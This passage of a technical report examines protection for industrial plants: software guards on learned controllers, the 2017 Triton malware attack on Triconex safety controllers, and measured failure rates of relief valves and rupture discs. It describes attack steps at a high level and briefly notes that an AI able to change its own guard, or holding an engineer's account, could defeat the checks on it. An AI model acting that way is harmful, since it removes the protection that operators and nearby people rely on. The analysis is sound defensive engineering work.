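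In a larger test the gate intervened 590 times, but in 534 of those cases the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, which could make normal operation inadmissible. Engineers therefore have to choose the specification and the limits together. The gate also had an advantage it would not have in a real plant, because its model was a copy of the simulated column and future changes in the feed were almost the only source of prediction error.

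Shields have a more mixed record. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) cut lines in a small simulated grid and counted how many of 200 steps it survived. The average was 50 with an unprotected policy, 158 with a shield, and all 200 with a shield and a policy that chose from a few high-level actions. Yet with the shield alone, the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average, probably because the shield replaced blocked actions with doing nothing, which cannot relieve an overloaded line. On a much larger grid, every version survived every step, even without the shield.

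Operators can also test a policy before letting it run the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) searches for the noise, delays and faults under which a policy fails, then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The plant would still need protection during operation, because some unsafe policies are approved.

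It also matters which policy a guarantee covers. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certifies one learned policy for a simulated building with a margin of about 2°C, but its main reported energy saving comes from a different, uncertified policy. Overall, algorithm development is well ahead of the field evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about cooling, one of the areas where learned control is most mature.

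### What official guidance asks for

The main official document is the joint guidance that CISA and partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies urge caution and human oversight, and ask plants to set safe operating bounds and thresholds for switching back to non-AI control. They also ask plants to work out how to bypass or replace a failed AI system and to include those steps in their safety procedures. Where AI actively updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to bring in a human. They are firmest about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

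The guidance does not require protection that is independent of the AI. It is voluntary, and a plant could follow much of it while running the AI, the bounds check and the fallback controller on one server. It favors designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to it. That works for an AI that only gives advice, but one that controls valves must be able to send commands back into that network. The guidance also allows software thresholds to shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as a plant gains experience, which would make the limits harder to check.

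The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards mostly concern office computing. Nuclear regulation is stricter. According to *GURU*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in a 2024 assessment that it expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. Rules on physical separation tend to come from standards for particular equipment, such as API 670 for turbine trips, and apply whether or not the controller is an AI.

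### What the guard shares with the controller

The main objection to software limits is that the guard often uses the same sensors, computer and update system as the controller it supervises. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream or map. An intruder can also attack the guard through its inputs, its program or its outgoing commands, the same three points that Lampe and Gold list for an ordinary control loop.

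How serious this is depends on what causes the dangerous command. If the policy is badly trained or meets an unfamiliar situation, and everything else works, a guard on the same server can stop the command. Most of the experiments above test this case. If a sensor is faulty, the guard needs its own sensor, but it can still share a computer with the policy. An intruder who controls the server can defeat both programs, and an AI with permission to change its own guard could defeat the guard.

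Separate hardware solves this last problem only if the separation is complete. The guard needs its own sensors and a processor whose program nobody can change over the network. It also has to be the last device before the valve, so that no one can alter a command after the check. Updates need to be separate too, which is easy to overlook. Engineers may retrain a learned controller often, and if the same account can install new versions of the controller and the guard, an attacker who steals its password can replace both, even if they run on separate machines.

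A simple guard can meet these conditions. The cap for the water tank needs two readings and a little arithmetic, which fixed digital logic could handle. A float valve can do something similar without electronics by gradually closing the inlet as the water rises. It could be set to follow the same inequality without the outflow term. At 0.28 metres it would let in 0.03 litres a second, where the software allows 0.08. The difference is the outflow, which only the software measures.

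Rosenthal's gate, by contrast, has to simulate a column with 82 state variables, and someone would have to update its model whenever the real column changed. The guards that restrict operation least therefore tend to be the hardest to isolate.

Even complete separation between the controller and its guard does not correct a mistake in a model they share. If engineers train a policy on a simulator and build the guard from the same simulator, both may handle a fouled heat exchanger incorrectly. This is a common-cause failure like those that concern nuclear regulators. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or sensors reduce this risk. A pressure trip with a fixed threshold runs no simulation, although engineers still have to choose it correctly.

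A plant can use both a software guard and a fixed trip, and the guard reduces the number of demands on the trip. In the flare drum example, going from two demands a year to twenty raised the requirement for the instrumented function from SIL 2 to SIL 3. If a learned controller caused that increase, even a guard that missed one in ten demands would bring the requirement back to SIL 2. If an intruder disabled the guard, however, the plant would depend entirely on the protection behind it.

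## What the Triton attack shows about programmable safety controllers

Many plants use programmable safety controllers as the protection behind the control system. In 2017, intruders reprogrammed several of these controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They were Triconex units from the French company Schneider Electric, each with three processors that check one another. The intruders' software, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, was the first publicly known malware made for safety controllers. It caused two emergency shutdowns but no explosion or toxic release. The case shows what an intruder can do to a well-built digital safety layer, but we can only infer what a non-programmable layer would have prevented.

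### Two shutdowns

The intruders entered the company's office network in May 2017, according to the US charges described in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. They moved to a server that stored plant data, then used stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. In June they put an early version of Triton on one controller, which started an emergency shutdown within minutes.

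The plant took the shutdown for an equipment fault. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack, blamed Schneider for missing it. Schneider replied that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory in California, which cut their power and erased their memory. Its engineers could therefore check only whether the hardware worked, and it did. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the US government's analysis of the malware, supports that explanation because it shows that Triton's changes lasted only until a full reset, so a bench test could not have revealed them. The shutdown had no apparent cause in the process, which was another clue, but the plant restarted and the intruders had two more months of access.

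At 7:43 pm on 4 August, according to E&E News, safety controllers shut down part of the complex again while the control room's screens showed nothing unusual. (Dark Reading dates this to 7 August.) Engineers searched more widely this time and found traffic between the office network and plant workstations that should have been isolated from it. Investigators then discovered Triton and at least six compromised controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week. When its security team introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers on file to receive the codes themselves.

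In 2018, FireEye, a US security firm that the plant hired, linked the attack to a state research institute in Moscow, partly because someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read about Triton. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific proof of who wrote the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. In March 2022, the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The charges are allegations and do not name the refinery. The British government has said it was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy notes that earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh.

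### Why three processors did not help

*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early report by the US industrial security firm Dragos, explains that all three processors in a Triconex controller run the same logic and vote on each output. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller treats that processor as faulty and ignores it. But engineers have to be able to update the program, and an update goes to all three processors.

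Suppose such a controller protects the pressure vessel described in the earlier sections and should shut the inlet at 9.5 bar. An intruder has reprogrammed it to wait until 15 bar, so the inlet is still open when the pressure reaches 11 bar.

| State of the controller | The three votes at 11 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Shut, shut, shut | The inlet closes |
| One processor has failed | Shut, shut, stay open | The inlet closes, and the controller reports a fault |
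| All three have the intruder's program | Stay open, stay open, stay open | The inlet stays open, and there is no disagreement to report |

Schneider's Trident, a sister model of the controller at Petro Rabigh, is certified to SIL 3, but that rating assumes the controller is running the program its engineers approved, so it does not cover a controller whose program has been altered without their approval. Standards writers had noticed this gap before Triton. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Cybersecurity* quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, which requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system.

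The comparison between processors seems to have saved the plant, though in a different way. In a technical analysis cross-posted from the blog of the security firm Midnight Blue, samvartaka writes that the controllers reportedly went to a safe state because a validation check between the three processors failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

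Defenders of digital protection can fairly count the 2017 shutdown as a success. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* emphasises that a ten-year-old controller still took the plant to a safe state after intruders breached it. But the shutdown depended on mistakes that attackers can correct. In a test described in CISA's report, a modified version of the implant without the known bugs could run arbitrary code on a controller. The safe shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the same design would stop a more careful attacker.

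### What the key was for

Each controller also had a physical key switch with four positions: run, remote, program and stop. The controller is supposed to accept a new program only in the program position, so somebody has to walk to the cabinet before anyone can change the safety logic. *Security for Safety System Logic Solvers*, from Emerson, another maker of safety systems, says the main advantage of a key switch is that a remote attacker cannot turn it.

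At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the keys on several controllers in the program position during normal operation, and the intruders could overwrite only those controllers. Kfir, the chief technology officer of the security firm Radiflow, says operators often do this so that engineers can make changes remotely. Operators also forget to turn the key back. Emerson notes that a controller cannot turn its own key back, and that the system keeps no record of who unlocked it.

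The key also gave less physical protection than it appeared to. According to samvartaka, a function in the control program can override the write protection in the run position, and the engineers' programming software can override the stop position. CISA found that Triton, once installed, accepted the attackers' commands in any key position. Even if staff had turned every key to run after the infection, the attackers would have kept control until someone fully reset the controllers.

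Even a careful plant sometimes has to turn the controller's key to the program position. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's first report on the malware, notes that plants may need to reprogram safety systems fairly often. Suppose engineers do so every two months and leave the key in the program position for four hours each time. The controller is open to changes for 24 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time. An intruder who tries once at a random moment will almost certainly fail, but one who can wait inside the network will have an opportunity within two months.

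Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) reports flaws in the module that connects a Triconex controller to a network. An intruder could exploit them even with the key in the run position and leave malware waiting on the module until somebody turned the key. Schneider had already fixed the flaws without documenting them, so a plant with current software would have been safe from this attack. Dragos considers similar weaknesses likely in other safety controllers with add-on network modules.

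### What the attackers wanted

Nobody has recovered the instructions that Triton would have delivered to the controllers. The malware gave the attackers a way to change the safety logic, but they were discovered before they had visibly used it. Any account of their aim is therefore an inference.

Many investigators think the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems*, a law firm's summary, quotes FireEye's judgement, made with "moderate confidence", that the attacker was developing the ability to do so and shut the plant down by accident. The US indictment alleges the same purpose. Dragos' chief executive, Robert Lee, called Triton the first malware "specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek. The best evidence for this purpose is that the attackers had compromised both the control system and the safety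 system, and repeatedly tried to load logic into the safety controllers, which they would not have needed to do if they only wanted to stop production.

Others think the intruders were preparing for later. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and Gutmanis suggested that the plant may have been a testing ground. This would explain why nobody found a final set of instructions. It also fits with the improving relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia in 2017.

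The two readings differ more about timing than about purpose. Apart from reconnaissance, controlling a safety controller is useful mainly for stopping a plant or letting it become dangerous, and the intruders had easier ways to stop it. They most likely wanted the option of causing damage, whether or not they had decided to use it. CISA considers it very likely that someone developed a companion tool to upset the process itself, but nobody has found one.

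An intruder's access to a safety controller can be dangerous even if the intruder never uses it. ICS-CERT explains that the danger arises when the process needs the controller, because a compromised controller does not make a healthy process misbehave. If an intruder's changes had stopped a controller from responding, and the process produced one accidental demand a year on average, the chance of at least one demand in the two months between the shutdowns would have been 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. There is no evidence that Triton disabled a trip in that period, but people who experiment on working safety controllers could disable one by mistake.

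### Which accidents a relief valve would have stopped

Security analysts agree that other safety equipment limits what an attack like Triton can achieve. CISA warns of physical harm if an attacker degrades both the process and its safety system, "barring the presence of additional safety mechanisms". Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* says that any mechanical safety systems limit the damage an attacker can do through the controller. Dragos expects a plant's usual layers of protection to reduce the worst damage in most cases.

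How far these general statements apply to Petro Rabigh depends on the hazard. The compromised controllers protected equipment including burners and sulfur recovery units. A sulfur recovery unit burns part of the hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, that refineries remove from fuel, and turns the rest into sulfur. Gutmanis named a release of this gas as the worst case, along with explosions from high pressure and temperature. The table covers some accidents that could happen in such units. It is based on ordinary engineering principles, not on the actual valves and wiring at Petro Rabigh.

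| What an intruder might cause | Would a relief valve stop it? | Another safeguard without software |
|---|---|---|
| A closed outlet raises the pressure in a vessel | Yes, if the valve is large enough and its discharge pipe is clear | A vessel strong enough for the highest possible pressure |
| Fuel keeps entering a furnace after the flame goes out, then ignites | No; the pressure stays normal until the explosion, which is too fast for the valve | A flame detector wired through a relay to the fuel valves |
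| Flow through a furnace's tubes stops and they overheat | Not reliably; very hot steel can split below the valve's set pressure | A low-flow or high-temperature switch wired to the fuel valves |
| The flame in a sulfur unit goes out and hydrogen sulfide leaves through the stack | No; the gas escapes through an open path at normal pressure | A flame detector wired to the unit's gas inlet valve |

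Relief valves would have reliably stopped only the first of these. A plant with plenty of relief valves but no hardwired burner interlocks would have depended on the safety controller to prevent the other three accidents. A Security PHA Review would have marked those scenarios as hackable.

The burner interlocks could be built without software, since relays managed burners before programmable controllers did, but the flame detectors would have to be free of software too. Closing the gas inlet of a sulfur unit, however, traps hydrogen sulfide upstream, where the pressure rises until a relief valve opens. The valve must discharge to a lit flare, or it will release the toxic gas unburned.

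Triton therefore supports keeping other non-programmable safeguards as well as relief valves. To survive the loss of its safety controller, a plant needs a non-programmable safeguard for each of its worst accidents. For fired equipment, that safeguard is usually a hardwired interlock.

### Whether good practice would have been enough

Advocates of digital protection reply that Petro Rabigh didn't follow the instructions. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* states that the malware needed access to the safety network and the controller's key switch to be in the program position. The manufacturer had told users in its manuals to isolate the network and never to leave the key in that position. Either precaution would have stopped this version of Triton.

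Both precautions are also fairly easy to take. Dragos describes a firewall that lets other systems read data from the safety controller but blocks changes. Engineers then have to walk to a workstation on the protected side to reprogram the controller, a small burden because safety logic seldom changes. One-way hardware or a completely separate network gives even stronger protection. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* recommends removing the key when nobody is using it, and the FBI wants an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position. Since an intruder might control those screens, a lamp wired directly to the key switch would be a useful addition.

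The reply is correct about this malware, but it assumes that a plant's staff know when its precautions have lapsed. Gutmanis said that Petro Rabigh had a secure architecture on paper, but a badly configured firewall zone let the intruders through from the office network. Government and Schneider investigators also later found two flaws in the controller's built-in software, contradicting the early claim that Triton exploited no flaw in the product. Schneider fixed both in a version released in June 2018.

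Newer security features protect the controller only if the engineering workstation is secure. CISA notes that a Triconex controller can restrict which computers may connect to it, and that later models check digital certificates before accepting a program. But an intruder who controls the authorised workstation can use its address and certificates. An AI with an engineer's account on that workstation would have the same access without breaking in.

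Mechanical safeguards also depend on discipline, as the plant with the disabled relief valves showed. If the key is in the wrong position 10% of the time, the firewall has a serious gap 10% of the time, and these lapses are independent, both defences are down 1% of the time, which matches a relief valve with a PFDavg of 0.01. But an intruder can look for lapses over the network and wait until both defences are down. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders learned which controllers would accept a new program before they tried to install one. They could not have learned from a workstation whether a relief valve had stuck, so they could not have counted on an attack succeeding against a vessel protected by one. Good practice makes an attack much harder, but it cannot fully replace a non-programmable safeguard against the worst accidents.

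### Safety controllers after 2017

The people behind Triton kept looking for targets. The Department of Justice alleges that between February and July 2018 they studied US refineries and tried and failed to break into the company that owned them. SecurityWeek reports that the group also pursued sites in other regions that used different makes of safety system. By April 2019, CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, listed victims in the Middle East and North America. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) said that US agencies had no information that these actors had intentionally disrupted American energy infrastructure.

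The FBI warned in March 2022 that the institute was still targeting the energy sector and that plants were still using the older, vulnerable controllers. It also thought attackers could design a similar attack against other makes of controller. CISA found that many of Triton's files had become publicly available, so attackers could build on them. Adapting them would still take considerable work, because Triton worked on only one controller model and a narrow range of software versions, and causing a particular accident requires detailed knowledge of the plant.

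Attackers have also gained better access to the ordinary control systems that safety controllers back up. In April 2022, the US government warned that some attackers could take full control of several kinds of industrial device (S&P Global, 2022). In September 2025, hackers from the group Sector16 got into a natural gas facility in Poltava, Ukraine, according to US prosecutors quoted in Energy Connects' *Russian Hacker Pleads Guilty in Oil and Gas Facility Attacks*. If intruders compromise a plant's control system, the plant depends on safety controllers that the same intruders may later learn to change.

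## How often relief valves and rupture discs fail

A relief valve can rust shut even though no intruder can reprogram it. The most detailed public record of such failures comes from the Savannah River nuclear site, which tests all its relief valves in one workshop. In *Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis*, Gross and Harris describe a plan to test the site's 3,500 valves less often. By the time of *Validation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Time to Failure*, the workshop was handling about 1,200 valves a year and had more than 7,000 test records. The engineers hoped to save money on testing, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

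### How the workshop tests a valve

Technicians test a used valve "as found", before anyone cleans or adjusts it. They raise the pressure at its inlet until it pops open, then divide that pressure by the set pressure.

| Ratio | Opening pressure of a valve set to 10 bar | Savannah River's response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.1 | Above 11 bar | Staff dismantle, clean and repair the valve |
| 1.3 or more | 13 bar or more | The valve has failed its test |
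| 1.5 or more | 15 bar or more | The valve counts as stuck shut, because pipes and vessels might break before it opened |

A valve counted as stuck shut may still open on the test stand, but at far too high a pressure. The worst one opened at 3.4 times its set pressure.

The first lift is the most informative because it can free a stuck valve. Stainless steel surfaces that a spring presses together can stick to each other. Bukowski, Gross and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions*, report that such adhesions form in about half of new valves with stainless steel seats and discs, and that breaking them takes extra gas pressure. After the first lift, technicians try to repeat the test three times. Several valves that had stuck shut opened close to their set pressure in these repeats, so a workshop that recorded only the second lift would have passed them.

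*Estimated SIL Levels and Risk Comparisons for Relief Valves* (Mitchell, Gross and Harris, 2012) analysed 935 used valves that a workshop tested between May 2003 and January 2011. The valves had spent an average of almost four years in service. On average, they opened 3.8% above their set pressure. Twenty-two failed, including 12 that were stuck shut.

A test can show that a valve has failed, but not when. Staff therefore dismantled each failed valve, estimated from its condition the period in which the fault had developed, and took the midpoint as the time of failure. They counted a valve that passed as having survived at least until its test. Mitchell and colleagues then fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to rise with age. For valves on air, gas and steam, the curve gives a probability of 0.025 that a valve fails within five years. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.016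 to 0.041, because few valves failed. Valves on liquids were significantly more likely to fail.

### Why SIL 2 was out of reach

The results for air, gas and steam give an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.006 over the time between tests, which is in the SIL 2 band. But a valve might behave differently in the plant than on a test stand, so Mitchell and colleagues corrected for this.

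Of the 913 valves that passed, 25 had opened at between 1.15 and 1.3 times their set pressure. Mitchell and colleagues supposed that half of these might have failed in a real emergency. They therefore trusted a passed test at (913 − 12.5) ÷ 913, or 0.986. Similarly, five of the 22 failed valves had failed only narrowly, and half of those might have worked in the plant, so they trusted a failed test at 0.886. If F is the probability of failure on the test stand, then:

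probability of failure in the plant = 0.886 × F + 0.014 × (1 − F)

With F at 0.006, the result is 0.019, which is SIL 1. Even if F were zero, the formula would give 0.014, and SIL 2 requires less than 0.01. More frequent tests could not bring the result below 0.01, because the doubt is about the test itself.

The 0.014 is a judgement about borderline valves, none of which was seen to fail in service. A valve that opens at 12 bar instead of 10 still protects a vessel that can briefly withstand 13. An owner who has confirmed that margin could reasonably ignore most of the correction, and valves for air, gas and steam could then reach SIL 2. However, the American Petroleum Institute's guideline gives only 0.90 confidence to a passed test, which would leave a failure probability of at least 0.10 and put the valve outside even SIL 1. The safety level of an ordinary relief valve therefore depends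 heavily on what people assume about the test.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated whether the site could test less often. They assumed that each valve faces one demand in 100 years and that a failure then costs $6 million on average. For air, gas and steam, waiting about five years between tests instead of four would add $160 a year to the expected loss per valve and save about the same amount, $156, in inspections. For liquids, it would add $448 and save the same $156. These figures depend on demands being very rare. If a controller or an intruder caused one demand a year, the added loss for air, gas and steam would rise from $160 to $16,000 a year.

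### What made 13 valves stick

Savannah River also investigates why valves fail. In *Results of Root Cause Analyses of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Failures*, Bukowski and Gross (2010) examined 44 failed valves from more than 5,600 tests of new and used valves. They report that dealing with some of the causes markedly improved later results.

The 2014 study by Bukowski and colleagues focuses on an especially troublesome group: small, low-pressure valves with stainless steel seats and discs and at least one carbon steel part. In 195 tests of used valves, 13 (6.7%) were stuck shut, compared with 1.3% of the 935 valves in the 2012 study.

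| Cause | Valves stuck shut | Could the owner have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesion between stainless steel surfaces | 2 | No |
| Wrong spring, fitted by the manufacturer | 2 (the same valve twice) | No |
| Corrosion where two different metals touched | 2 | Perhaps, by buying a different design |
| Carbon steel parts where the site needed stainless steel | 2 | Yes |
| Outdoor use without weather protection | 1 | Yes |
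| Test 11 to 15 months overdue | 4 | Probably |

The valve with the wrong spring shows how a defect can get past careful testing. When new in 2001, it opened at 0.94 times its set pressure, which looked normal. It opened at 2.4 times the set pressure in 2004 and at 3.2 times in 2007, and both times the next three lifts were fine. Under the rules, staff could have returned it to service in 2007 without taking it apart, but they dismantled it because of its history and found the wrong spring.

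Data from these failures can be used in Bukowski and colleagues' corrected formula, PFDavg ≈ P + ½ × (1 − P) × λ × T, where P accounts for valves that are stuck from the start or soon afterwards. The valves were in service for a combined 737.7 years, and the time between tests (T) averaged 3.8 years.

| Which failures count | P | λ per year | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the six in the table's first three rows, all developing in service | 0 | 6 ÷ 737.7 = 0.0081 | 0.015 |
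| All 13, all developing in service | 0 | 13 ÷ 737.7 = 0.0176 | 0.033 |
| All 13, with the two adhesions present almost from the start | 2 ÷ 195 = 0.010 | 11 ÷ 737.7 = 0.0149 | 0.038 |
| The same, plus two new valves that were already stuck when installed | 4 ÷ 195 = 0.021 | 0.0149 | 0.048 |

International standards require only the first calculation, which assumes perfect maintenance. The last calculation describes a plant that does not test new valves before installing them. Savannah River does test them, and the two additional failures are estimated from those tests. A supplier could therefore quote a failure probability of 0.015 in good faith for a valve that is three times as likely to fail in the customer's plant.

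PFDavg also depends on when a valve fails. A valve that sticks on its first day gives no protection until the next test, while one that sticks at a random time protects the plant for half the interval on average. Moving the two adhesions to the start of the interval therefore raises PFDavg from 0.033 to 0.038, although the number of failures stays the same.

### Later results

In response, Savannah River staff put soft plastic caps on outlet pipes to keep out rain, insects and birds' nests, replaced carbon steel washers with stainless steel ones, and stopped using some models with high failure rates. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) extends the record to August 2014, by which time 29 of 1,447 used valves had failed, 15 of them stuck shut. The share that opened at 1.1 times the set pressure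 or higher fell from 9.5% before 2011 to 5.2% afterwards, mainly because of better results on air. The share that failed outright fell from 2.3% to 1.2%, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Results of Statistical Analysis of Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data*, by the safety consultancy exida, analyses tests from three other large operating companies. It estimates that 1% to 1.6% of valves were faulty from the start, and that these accounted for the vast majority of failures. Later failures occurred at a rate of at most about 0.0009 a year. With four years between tests, they would add only ½ × 0.0009 × 4 = 0.0018 to the PFDavg, compared with at least 0.01 from the initial failures. Testing every year instead would lower the total by little more than a tenth, so a plant might gain more from testing valves just before it installs them.

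The low failure rate holds only for a useful life of four to five years, after which wear and corrosion raise it, so plants cannot leave valves in service indefinitely. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) likewise found that none of the data from the previous decade supported longer intervals.

The best results come from valves with soft seats, which seal with an elastomer instead of metal on metal and so do not suit very hot service. *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data* (Bukowski, Goble and Harris, 2021) reports one failure among 271 such valves at Savannah River in 9.3 million hours, or about 1,060 years of service. The failure rate is therefore about 0.0009 a year, which gives a PFDavg of about 0.002 with four years between tests. A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, but even its upper 95% limit, about 0.0045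 a year, would give a PFDavg of 0.009, just within SIL 2. These estimates are not corrected for plant conditions. For this valve, the same study predicts 226 failures per billion hours at a site with a below-average safety culture and 87 at an average one.

### Rupture discs

A rupture disc has no sliding parts, so it cannot rust in place. Discs are also less likely than relief valves to foul or plug, according to training notes from TTE. Their main weakness is fatigue. The manufacturer ZOOK gives the example of a disc rated at 10 bar that may burst at up to 10% below its rating, or 9 bar. For a good service life, the operating pressure should stay below 90% of that lower figure, or 8.1 bar. The pressure vessel in the earlier examples runs at 8.5 bar, so this disc would wear out too soon, and a learned controller that raised the pressure to 9 bar would shorten its life further.

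Fatigue usually makes a disc burst early, which stops production but leaves the vessel safe. Many installation mistakes have the same effect. Fike, another manufacturer, warns that tilted flanges or overtightened bolts can crush the thin metal, and that loose bolts can let the disc slip. It also recommends replacing discs on a regular schedule.

Other mistakes are dangerous. Some domed discs burst well above their rating if someone installs them upside down. If ice or solid deposits block the outlet pipe, the disc may burst at its rated pressure and still release nothing. A pinhole can also be dangerous when the disc sits beneath a relief valve to keep corrosive gas away from the valve. A disc responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so if 2 bar leaks into the gap above a 10-bar disc, the vessel has to reach 12 bar before the disc bursts. Fabrico, a maintenance supplier,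 notes that the design code therefore requires a way to detect pressure in the gap.

Very few public figures exist on how often rupture discs fail. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, collects test results for many kinds of safety equipment, but the list in its *Krav til selskapenes rapportering av ytelse av barrierer* (2018) does not include rupture discs. Data are scarce partly because testing a disc destroys it. Manufacturers instead burst a few samples from each batch, which checks the burst pressure well but provides little evidence about rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one disc in 100 would fail, a manufacturer would have to burst about 300 without a failure. The samples are also new, so these tests can't measure the effects of blocked pipes or years of corrosion. A plant that credits a disc with a PFDavg of 0.01 is relying mostly on engineering judgement.

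Despite the thin data, a disc can be a good backup to a relief valve. TTE's notes suggest using discs as a second device for rare events that need a large opening. Pressure vessel codes generally let a second device open at up to 5% above the vessel's rating. A 10.5-bar disc of ZOOK's type could tolerate normal operation at 8.5 bar. If the relief valve fails on 0.03 of demands and the disc on 0.01, and the failures are independent, both would fail on 0.0003 of demands. The failures should be largely independent because a disc has no spring or stem to stick, but the two devices would need separate outlet pipes so that one blockage could not disable both.

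### Comparison with programmable protection

Norway publishes test results for both relief valves and HIPPS, the instrumented systems that shut off inflow when pressure rises. Its onshore plants test the HIPPS valve together with the sensor, logic and solenoid. The onshore figures come from Havtil's report for 2025, and the offshore figures from its *Risikonivå utviklingstrekk 2025*.

| Equipment | Failures in all years | Failures in 2025 |
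|---|---|---|
| Onshore relief valves, since 2006 | 1,871 of 63,182 tests (3.0%) | 51 of 2,512 (2.0%) |
| Onshore HIPPS and similar fast-closing valves, since 2008 | 52 of 12,049 tests (0.4%) | 2 of 758 (0.3%) |
| Offshore relief valves, since 2005 | 5,409 of 205,613 tests (2.6%) | 111 of 5,028 (2.2%) |

Onshore relief valves failed about seven times as often per test as the HIPPS. This strongly supports the case for digital protection, though the exact ratio is unreliable. A system tested twice as often will show about half as many failures per test, and the totals do not include test intervals. Operators also define a failed relief valve differently. Of the 52 HIPPS failures, 21 occurred in 2022, which suggests a shared cause or a change in reporting.

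Havtil also warns that some plants retest a failed valve and report a success if it works the second time. For relief valves, this would hide the adhesions that Savannah River finds on the first lift, so more valves may fail than plants report.

If faults develop at a steady rate, PFDavg is about half the share of tests that find a failure. The onshore results then give roughly 0.015 for relief valves (SIL 1) and 0.002 for HIPPS (SIL 2). Companies often specify HIPPS to SIL 3, so observed performance seems somewhat worse than usually claimed. Such claims normally come from calculations. According to *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*, international standards expect designers to show by quantitative analysis that a safety system performs well enough. That analysis can leave out poor maintenance, as the minimum calculation for a relief valve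 does.

None of these numbers accounts for deliberate attack. An altered HIPPS program could behave normally during a test, and relief valve tests don't account for physical sabotage either. But only the relief valve's failure rate still applies once a network intruder controls the programmable equipment. With a PFDavg of 0.015 for a full-sized relief valve and 0.002 for a HIPPS, the relief valve would prevent more accidents if an intruder who had disabled the HIPPS caused more than about 1.3% of demands. Below that share, the HIPPS would do better, but a plant that can afford both doesn't need to estimate the share.

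### Closed valves and overdue tests

Many plants install a hand-operated isolation valve below the relief valve so that staff can remove the relief valve without shutting down the process. If someone forgets to reopen the isolation valve, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel. None of the 13 stuck valves at Savannah River had a closed isolation valve beneath it, but the workshop could not have detected one, because a relief valve on a test stand is no longer connected to the isolation valve.

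Such mistakes can easily add more to a relief valve's PFDavg than the measured failure rate does. Isolating a relief valve for two days each year while the vessel stays in use adds 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.005. Leaving one isolation valve in 100 closed for the whole interval adds 0.01. Plants can lock isolation valves open and check them on regular rounds. They can also fit two relief valves with a changeover valve that always leaves one connected.

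Havtil (2026) reports that the hours of overdue preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed offshore installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that several installations had not done safety-critical work on schedule. Relief valves on an average installation failed 2.5% of their tests in 2025. Fourteen of 71 installations exceeded the industry's own limit of 4%, which is higher than its limits for the other safety equipment in the survey.

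Norwegian operators have also chosen to test offshore relief valves less often, and say they adjusted the intervals to each valve's history and importance. The number of tests fell from 11,212 in 2016 to 5,028 in 2025. If operators had doubled every interval and faults developed steadily, the share of tests that failed should have roughly doubled, but it rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%. Operators may have chosen reliable valves for the longer intervals, or many of the faults may have been present from the start. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a valve stuck from the start leaves the plant unprotected for longer when tests are further apart.

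An intruder who broke into a plant's computerised maintenance system could also make relief valves less reliable by postponing their tests. Savannah River, like many plants, keeps its records in such a system. For the troublesome group of valves, testing every 7.6 years instead of every 3.8 would raise PFDavg from 0.033 to at least 0.067. The delay would take years to have much effect, and a technician could discover it by comparing the schedule with a test date stamped on the valve's tag.

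## Limiting chemical dosing capacity in water treatment

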